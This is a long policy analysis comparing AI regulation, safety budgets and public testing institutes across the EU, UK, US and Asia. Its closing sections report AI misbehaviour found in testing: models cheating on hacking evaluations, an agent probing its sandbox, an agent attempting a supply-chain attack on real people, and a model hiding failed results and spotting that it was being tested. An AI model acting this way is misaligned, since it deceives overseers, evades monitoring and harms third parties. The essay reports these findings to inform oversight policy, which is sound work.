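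A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document how they made them and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties are the closest any of the seven places comes to legally requiring frontier laboratories to deal with the dangers that Amodei described.

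The law has been changing while it comes into force. A package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the date as 27 July). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, sets out the revised timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
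| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children |
| August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education |
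| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were originally due in August 2026, and those for regulated products in August 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the law, so it doesn't have to work out for itself what the Act's wording requires. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies for these standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

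Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Her criticism is persuasive in the case of firms that hesitate because they don't know what the law will require, a common complaint in the OECD's survey. The delay postpones their compliance costs but prolongs their uncertainty. Still, starting on time without standards might have been worse, since companies would have had to pay for compliance work and then perhaps redo it.

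The EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses, the rules most likely to slow adoption in ordinary firms, but left the duties on frontier developers in place. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the package expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. So the EU has, perhaps partly by accident, made adoption easier while becoming stricter about the frontier. It moved away from stricter rules on compensation in 2025, when the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI.

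The AI Office has considerable powers but limited capacity. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports. When the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Gao adds that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for the rest of the law, although the deadline was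 August 2025.

Enforcement has begun, though. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Questioning a developer after an incident is a much weaker step than blocking a model, but British and Japanese officials had no equivalent law that would have let them require an answer.

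### The United Kingdom

British governments have promised a law on frontier AI and then held back. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy. By 2022 ministers had settled on what they called a "pro-innovation" approach, which would leave AI to existing regulators. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicines and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but nobody would regulate the underlying models. After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up its testing institute and held the Bletchley summit, but it still didn't regulate how companies develop models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill this gap but hadn't done so a year later.

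The British government moved faster on adoption. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contained 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030 and a routine for public services to find promising AI tools, test them quickly and spread those that work. The plan set no target for the share of firms using AI. In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, still argued for adoption mainly in terms of national success, telling an adoption summit that the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026)).

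The tone changed in the autumn under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. On 12 October, Narayan opened a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), with the history of child labour. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people requires "institutions with deep expertise to act" as well as new laws.

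This is a good argument for public capacity, and close to Winter and Bullock's, but the history supports only half of the government's approach. Britain had factory laws before 1833 but no inspectors. Whatever success the four inspectors had came from their powers under the Factory Act of 1833 to enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish breaches of the law. AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no such powers, and in 2026 Britain had no frontier AI law.

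Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the minister had said a few days earlier that there was no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan's reasons were that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain and that the country lacks the data centres. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, thought this overstated the position. Copyright law does not ban training outright, since developers may use material they own or have licensed, though they risk being sued if they copy other people's work. A limit on training in Britain would also not cover models trained in California and used in British hospitals.

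The government has instead been extending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October ministers tabled an amendment that would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model. If Smith is right, Britain could acquire something like a frontier AI law through a cybersecurity bill, with very little debate. The bill had still not passed at the end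 of November.

Meanwhile Parliament pressed for a law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in British AI policy. The government has no legal right to see a model before release and no power to stop its release, and companies don't have to report accidents. The committee presents safeguards as a way to spread AI, since it thinks people won't adopt what they don't trust. The evidence for that link is thin, but the committee also argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to new models, and that argument doesn't depend on the link.

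Burnham sought agreement abroad first. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, lists what he wants other countries to accept, including independent checks on developers and quick reports of incidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that international agreement comes before any dedicated British law, so Burnham was asking other countries to agree to checks that his own government hadn't made compulsory.

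Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended that position on 6 December, arguing that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also fear that AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

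Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that helps to test Reynolds's fear. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Even with the AI Act, about nine releases in ten reached Europeans as soon as they reached Americans. Britain had delays without any frontier law, so other causes must explain part of the European figure. On the other hand, the EU is a much larger market, and a company that accepts European rules might not bother with British ones. The figures also count all releases equally, while Reynolds is worried about the few strongest models. Losing one of those could badly hurt a hospital defending itself against hackers. His argument is reasonable as a warning against a demanding law that Britain passes alone. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would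 put little burden on a laboratory and which the EU already imposes.

### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that is mainly about promotion, as its title suggests. Kraus translates it as a bill on the "Promotion of R&D and Utilization of AI-related Technologies". The law set up a headquarters of all the ministers, led by the prime minister, to handle both adoption and risk. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a plan that aims for 80% of the public to use AI eventually. The law requires companies to make an effort to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate when AI has violated people's rights and can give advice, but the law contains no fines. Japan therefore relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with ministries, which may work better on Japanese firms than on the American laboratories whose models most people use.

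South Korea promotes AI and imposes duties on its developers and users in a single law, in force since 22 January 2026. A strategy from September 2024 set adoption targets of 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector by 2030. Under the law, developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess and reduce risks and monitor for accidents. Organisations that use AI in sensitive fields such as health care and lending must arrange human oversight. Commentators quoted by Kraus called the law "far more innovation-friendly compared to the EU AI Act", a description that fits its penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the science ministry, which handles both promotion and enforcement, promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is too small to matter to a frontier laboratory, so the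 duty serves mostly to show companies what the government expects.

Singapore has no general AI law. Its 2023 strategy aimed to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000. In early 2026 the prime minister announced that he would lead a National AI Council to drive AI projects in manufacturing, transport and trade links, finance and health care. For safety, the government publishes detailed voluntary guidance and free testing software. In January 2026 it added guidance advising companies to limit what AI agents can access and to decide in advance which of their actions need human approval. Regulators still have binding powers in specific fields, including medical devices and banking. A small state that depends on foreign models may gain more from making careful adoption easy than from passing a law that foreign developers could avoid by leaving.

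### Targets and duties compared

The table lists numerical goals for use, not for training or computing power. A "safety duty" is a legal obligation on developers of powerful models to assess or reduce serious risks.

| | Target for use | Binding safety duty on developers | Who leads on adoption and on safety | Main change in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None in general; export controls on some models | White House; CAISI tests | From removing rules to intervening case by case |
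| China | 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Yes, for public services, mostly about content | Planning commission; internet regulator | AI Plus, labelling rules |
| EU | 75% of firms by 2030 (cloud, big data or AI) | Yes, for the most capable models | Commission for both, with national authorities | High-risk rules delayed, frontier rules enforced |
| UK | None | None; Cyber Bill pending | AI minister and a cabinet committee for both | AI minister in cabinet, but no frontier law |
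| Japan | 80% of the public, eventually | None | Prime minister's headquarters for both | Promotion law without fines |
| South Korea | 70% of industry, 95% of public sector by 2030 | Yes, with very small fines | Science ministry for both | Law in force from January 2026 |
| Singapore | None | None | Prime minister's council; sector regulators | Guidance on AI agents |

China, the EU and South Korea each combine a target for AI use with a binding duty, so it is hard to argue that a government must choose between the two. All three have weakened the duty in some way, though. China exempts AI that doesn't serve the public, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, and South Korea has kept its fines very low. Japan has a target and relies on cooperation. The United States, Britain and Singapore have neither a target for use nor a general safety duty on developers, and they depend on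 companies' consent for most of what they know about frontier models.

The United States has the most power over frontier laboratories but is among the countries without a general duty. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so an American law could regulate what happens inside them while they train their models. The EU can fine those companies or close its market to them, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before there was a product to keep off the market. Britain's G20 plan is partly an attempt to get round this problem, but it can't succeed without the United States.

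The numerical targets in the table are all for adoption, so a Chinese or Korean official who falls short of 70% may have to explain why. None of them has a counterpart for safety, such as a target for the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, or for the number of hospitals that could keep working for a week after an attack.

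## What safety work costs and who pays for it

Governments have no numerical targets for AI safety, but they publish figures for what they spend on it. These figures are easy to misread because announced money may go unspent for years, and because one country may publish a four-year total while another publishes a single year's budget.

### Promises and payments

In the United States, the president asks Congress to fund each federal agency. Congress may *authorise* a programme by law, which permits it and usually names an amount but provides no money. An agency can spend only what Congress then *appropriates*, normally for one year at a time, and sometimes it spends less. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend the money they have received.

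British governments settle more of their spending in advance. The Treasury agrees budgets with each department for several years in a spending review and can add to them in the yearly Budget. Parliament still has to vote on the money, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains in a memorandum on its 2025–26 spending. A government with a majority almost always wins that vote, so a British spending announcement is a better guide to later spending than an American budget request.

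The table shows the main sums for safety work and defences in the two countries.

| Money | Amount | Period | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, existing plan | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned, but the department can move it |
| AISI, addition | £120m | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| UK biosecurity | £165m | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| UK cyber defence (two new programmes) | £130m | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
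| UK unit for rogue AI agents | £40m | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| UK public services' cybersecurity | £24m | Not stated | Announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | One year | Appropriated |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28m | One year | Requested by the White House |
| CAISI, Obernolte's bill | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved by a House committee, not yet law |
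| CAISI, Obernolte's amendment | $100m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Withdrawn |

### Britain's October package

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists most of the British items. Biosecurity gets £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments. Cyber security gets £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend important systems, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for software flaws across the economy. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Budget added the unit for rogue agents and the money for public services four days later. The package also put £60 million more into the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

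The Treasury did not say how many years any of these sums would last, but it was clearer about some smaller ones. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and another £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

The missing dates matter a good deal for AISI. DSIT's table of research budgets (2025) lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, an amount meant only to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first. If AISI spreads the extra £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget rises to £100 million a year, and it can offer new staff three-year contracts. If it has to spend the whole £120 million in the first year, its budget triples to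 £180 million and then falls back to £60 million, which might suit a large purchase of computing time but would be a poor way to build a team.

### CAISI's budget

AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is eight times what Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026, although the American economy is far larger than the British one.

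The White House wants CAISI to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million, slightly above Roll Call's figure, and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. The request is higher than the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, also supports more than the bill's figure. Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment after conceding that nobody can yet say how much CAISI needs to do its job.

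The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a loss nearly seven times as large as CAISI's gain. It would also end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million programme that sends advisers to small manufacturers. Ding recommends this kind of service for spreading a technology, so ending it would work against the administration's goal of rapid adoption. The House's draft keeps the programme but cuts the laboratories slightly further.

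Congress has not finished any of this. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), and the Senate's version appeared only in mid-November. Since fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, agencies have been running on a temporary law that keeps spending at existing levels until 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expects another extension, probably into February or March. If Congress doesn't pass one, agencies will run out of money for the third time this year.

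Even a generous final budget would reach CAISI late. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March as the end date for the extension. If the extension runs until then and Congress grants the full $28 million, CAISI would have spent about $5.5 million in the first half of the year and have $22.5 million left for the second. It would have to spend at four times its previous rate, hiring scarce experts with no assurance that it could pay them the following year.

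### What ratios can and can't show

People often compare a government's spending on AI safety and AI promotion to see which it cares about more, but the result depends heavily on which announcements they pick. In October, Britain announced £479 million for AISI, biosecurity, cyber defence and the agents unit. According to Stan's list, the same package included £168 million for promoting AI: the Sovereign AI Fund, a scheme for buying research, a chip-design academy and local partnerships. On these figures, Britain spends almost three times as much on safety as on promotion.

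In June, however, ministers had announced £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £200 million for adoption (Stan, 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*). With the two packages added together, promotion gets three times as much as safety.

Adding more announcements doesn't necessarily improve the comparison, because ministers often announce the same money twice. In the 2025 spending review, the government promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026) records a Treasury minister listing a £500 million sovereign AI unit again the following March. Britain's main research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government release that UKPOL reprinted. But that total includes work UKRI does for DSIT, so some of it may also appear in DSIT's announcements.

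A safety budget can be part of a promotion budget. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan includes £240 million over four years for AISI. That is 12% of the total, but it isn't the ratio of safety to promotion spending, because the £2 billion includes AISI's funding. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* attributes about half of the £2 billion to computing power, which safety researchers can use too.

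A low ratio doesn't prove neglect, either, since some things cost more than others. Britain plans to spend £327 million on its weather service in 2026/27, more than five times AISI's planned budget. That tells us little about which risk ministers take more seriously, because a weather service needs supercomputers and observing stations, while an AI institute mostly needs people. *A decisive shift to power British AI* earmarks £400 million for the chips in one public supercomputer, enough to run AISI for more than six years at its planned budget.

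These sums are small next to company revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annualised revenue of over $100 billion, so they take in CAISI's yearly budget in less than an hour. That doesn't mean CAISI should have billions, since testing whether a model can help with an attack costs about the same whether a million people use the model or a billion do. The gap matters more for pay, because CAISI has to recruit from the same small group of people as these companies. The companies could also easily afford to contribute more.

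Safety spending can also be compared with AI's possible benefits. Koopman reports that the Treasury cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so even the low estimate is worth about £12 billion after one year, if people work as many hours as before. The £479 million would pay for itself if it saved 4% of that gain. This suggests that Britain can afford safety work, but nobody has shown that these projects would save even that much.

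### What counts as safety

The £479 million covers very different projects. AISI's £120 million pays for testing models and for research on their risks, and the £40 million unit will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. Almost everybody would count both, £160 million in total, as AI safety. The £65 million for disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments would be useful even without AI.

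Cyber defence is the hardest spending to classify because it serves both safety and adoption. Suppose the new centre finds a flaw in a hospital's appointment system. Repairing it protects patients' records from criminals who use AI, and also makes the hospital a safer place to install an AI note-taking tool. The Cyber Shield's money also includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies, which works as an industrial subsidy. The Treasury presents the whole programme partly as a way to "help drive adoption across businesses and public services".

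CAISI raises the same difficulty. Gates and Szakal say that its larger budget would pay for tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats. They also say it would speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and help American companies dominate foreign competitors. That purpose may not make the tests any worse, but an official short of money might choose to test a rival Chinese model before an American one.

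Governments could publish separate figures for work on AI models themselves, for defences against people who misuse them, and for general protection that would be worth having anyway, because a single total would be misleading in these cases. A rough count divides October's £479 million into £160 million for the first purpose and £319 million for the other two. Readers could decide for themselves how much of the £319 million to include.

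Finding flaws is also cheaper than repairing them. According to Stan, the AI minister reported in October that AI searches of some public bodies' systems had found 500 previously unknown flaws. The £24 million for public services has to cover hospitals, schools and local authorities. England alone has more than 24,000 schools, so if they received all of it, each would get less than £1,000.

### A worldwide figure

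There is no reliable total for what the world spends on AI safety research. The biggest gap is in the companies' accounts, which don't generally separate safety from other research. Separating them would be hard, since much of the work serves both purposes.

Worldwide spending on AI safety work is probably at least several hundred million dollars a year, and could be several times that. AISI and CAISI together have about $90 million a year, excluding AISI's October funding. Anthropic's move of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work may have been worth more than both budgets combined, if each person costs $1 million a year in pay and computing. Either worldwide figure is tiny compared with the average recommended spending in Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP, which would be over $2 trillion a year for the United States alone.

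### Ways to pay

Governments can pay for safety work out of taxes, charge AI companies for it, or accept help from them. A good arrangement would give testers a steady income, leave them free to publish results their funders dislike, and cost small firms little.

| Method | Stability | Independence | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Low | High from companies, lower from politicians | None directly |
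| Multi-year settlement | Fairly high | As above, with fewer chances to interfere | None directly |
| Fixed share of public AI spending | Depends on the spending | As for other public money | None directly |
| Levy on large developers | Fairly high if set in law | Good if companies can't negotiate it | Low, with a revenue threshold |
| Company gifts in kind | Low unless a contract guarantees them | Weakest | None directly |

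Annual budgets let elected politicians correct mistakes quickly, but CAISI shows that they work badly for an organisation that has to recruit experts. They also let a government punish an agency for unwelcome findings by cutting its funding the following year.

Multi-year settlements make that harder. AISI can plan on about £60 million a year until 2030, which is probably more useful to it than a larger sum for one year. But DSIT describes its figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that isn't producing the expected results. That flexibility is sensible for most research, but it is awkward for a testing body, whose most valuable result may be a warning that ministers don't want to hear.

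Reserving a fixed share of AI promotion budgets for safety would make safety spending grow automatically with promotion. In the United States, the Human Genome Project's funders set aside 3 to 5% of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. Under a 10% rule, Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan in June would have provided £110 million for safety, almost as much as AISI received in October.

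Officials could easily evade the rule, though, by relabelling repairs to a hospital's computers as AI safety. Safety spending would also jump whenever the government bought a supercomputer and fall when it stopped. Worst of all, a country that cut its own AI programmes would have to cut its defences too, even while foreign models became more dangerous. A minimum cash amount, with the percentage applying only above it, would solve that last problem.

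**A levy** makes the companies that create the risk pay for studying it. Many regulators are already funded this way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gets its budget from the firms it regulates, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, the amount in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. If it applied only above a high revenue threshold, startups would pay nothing, which would answer much of Sacks's complaint that safety rules favour big laboratories. The laboratories might pass the cost on to their customers, but a hospital that spends £100,000 a year on AI would pay at most £100 more.

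A levy works less well for a country with few of the customers. If 3% of that revenue came from Britain, a British levy would have to be about 2.7% to cover AISI's planned budget, and companies might respond by releasing models later. Several countries could share the cost of testing instead, since they need much the same information about the same models.

The drug fees also show how a levy can compromise a regulator. Every five years, the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry over the fees and what the agency will do in return, including how fast it reviews medicines. The fees have paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, but the companies regularly get to press for what they want. A legislature could avoid this by setting the rate for AI companies itself and sending the money to the testers through the treasury. Testers would then have no reason to worry that a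 harsh report would reduce their income.

### The biosecurity lab and its sponsors

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the clearest British example of company support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million in support, only a third of it public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models). Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will also help.

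The £200 million isn't the same as £200 million in cash. If a company charges twice what it costs to run its models, £100 million in credits costs it £50 million. Credits can't pay a biologist's salary or buy laboratory equipment, so the lab will need the government's £100 million for those. Credits also give researchers a reason to build their tools around two companies' models, which may make switching later expensive. But the lab will get access to some of the companies' most capable models, which money alone might not buy.

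Some of the usual worries about sponsorship matter less at this lab than they would at AISI, because the lab will start by developing ways to detect diseases early and to speed up vaccines and treatments, which doesn't require it to judge its sponsors' products. The conflict would become serious if its researchers discovered that one of those products makes it easier to design a dangerous virus. The sponsor would have a strong interest in delaying publication, and the lab would depend on that sponsor for its daily work. The lab will also help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs, which some of its partners may want to develop or help others develop.

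Access could also stop without anyone intending to pressure the lab, as it did for Anthropic's customers when American export controls applied. If this happened during an outbreak, a British lab that depended on the suspended models would lose them when it needed them most.

The government has made the lab an independent non-profit and promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities. Those are reasonable precautions, but the terms of the gifts matter more. The companies could commit their gifts for a fixed number of years, with no right to withdraw them after an unfavourable finding or to approve what the lab publishes. The government could publish the contracts and keep enough cash in reserve to buy another company's models if one supplier stopped providing its own. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would make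 the lab less dependent on AI companies, provided the donors don't own large stakes in them.

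## Public institutes that test AI

Money for safety work helps only if the people who receive it can keep up with AI companies. If a public testing body works too slowly, companies release their models before it has finished or, if the law requires them to wait, have their releases delayed. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have the longest records. Neither can block a release, so their records are better evidence of whether public testers can keep pace than of whether they slow companies down.

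### How AISI works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, DSIT, but it describes itself as working "like a startup" and doesn't hire like the rest of the department. British civil servants normally have to be hired through open competition, which can be slow, although the rules allow exceptions for urgent or specialist work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think AISI's recruitment has worked well, even though it pays less than companies do. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

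In the winter of 2023–24, AISI began testing models before their release. In its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Its staff test hacking skills with puzzles in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text. They also build *cyber ranges*, closed imitations of an organisation's network, and see how far an AI agent gets through a long attack on one. Other teams test whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, whether users can get round its safeguards, and whether it acts against its developers' intentions. A company that learns of a flaw through pre-release testing can fix it before releasing the model.

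Much of the testing software is free. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its main tool, Inspect, in April 2024, and several other national institutes and independent testers now use it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the institute added a playbook that it says other organisations can use to build "their own AISI". Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. With the free software, a small country can start testing without spending two years writing its own, though it still needs staff who understand the results.

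### What AISI has found

The earlier argument about restricting models depends partly on how long a restriction delays attackers, and AISI's results help estimate that delay. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital that gets early access to a closed model to look for flaws in its own systems now has less time to fix them before anyone can download an equally good model.

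The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the same trend in other ways. It reports that the length of hacking task a model can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. In biology, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of an open-weight protein model was an effective safeguard, but that further training could sometimes undo it.

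The effect of the testing is harder to determine. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but that count doesn't show how many the companies fixed or how many their own testers would have found anyway.

AISI has also had trouble with its own methods. Agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, so a tester on a tight budget will underestimate what a well-funded criminal could do. Models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In one experiment, an agent inside a supposedly sealed test environment worked out AISI's name and a staff member's identity.

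A worse failure came during a routine hacking test in 2026, when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. The accident was similar to OpenAI's at Hugging Face, so handing dangerous tests to the state doesn't make them safe. AISI published a report of the incident and later an investigation of why the model had behaved as it did. By October it had tightened its security, but it said that work remained.

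### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned in a four-page letter that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that present safety techniques have "significant limitations".

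Two accounts of the letter give its main figures. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that an average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work, compared with half a day at the start of the year. METR, an independent organisation that tests models, estimates that this makes models improve about twice as fast. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

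These numbers come from the companies or from METR's analysis of the companies' internal data. AISI could pass them on to the prime minister but had no obvious way to check them. This seriously limits a body whose job is to advise ministers, because the speed of research inside the laboratories is what worries people who want a slowdown.

AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are more useful as evidence. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the records of AI activity it had to check, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified. Laboratories run too many agents for people to check them all (about 30,000 at once on Anthropic's internal platform), so they rely on models for much of the checking. The model also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being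 tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The advice evidently reached the top of government quickly, but Burnham had already promised in September to put AI first on the G20's agenda, so the letter may have supported a decision more than it caused one. He also spoke more confidently than his advisers, who called the course of events highly uncertain. The Prime Minister's Office quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". AISI now has to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting on 14 and 15 December.

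### Access that depends on goodwill

No British law requires companies to submit models to AISI. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration dropped the request after 17 days, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports.

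Seventeen days is short, but AISI's early access may last only a few weeks. AISI can test a model after release much as any customer can, so it mostly loses time and any technical help the company would have given.

The episode supported both sides of the argument about legal powers that Liam Byrne and Jonathan Reynolds were having by December. It helped Byrne's side by showing that a phone call from another government can end a voluntary arrangement. But a British law wouldn't have solved the problem, because the companies would have had to either break it or defy the White House. They would most likely have released the models later in Britain.

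A British law would also have little power over what happens inside American laboratories, even though risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Burnham would like independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check developers' work, but this would require the companies' agreement or an American law.

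Cooperation can also give testers access that would be hard to require by law. AISI has attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, to see whether an agent could evade them. A company that resented a legal duty might hand over only the finished model. AISI says it hopes to work with companies to develop good practice that could later become formal standards, and that it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

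This is a good reason to keep the arrangement as voluntary as possible, but it doesn't show that a modest law would end it. The EU has had powers to inspect models since August 2026, and the companies still sell there. Britain could give ministers a reserve power to use only if a company stops cooperating. Companies that already share their models would lose very little, and a company considering whether to stop would know that ministers could use the power. It still wouldn't protect AISI against a determined White House.

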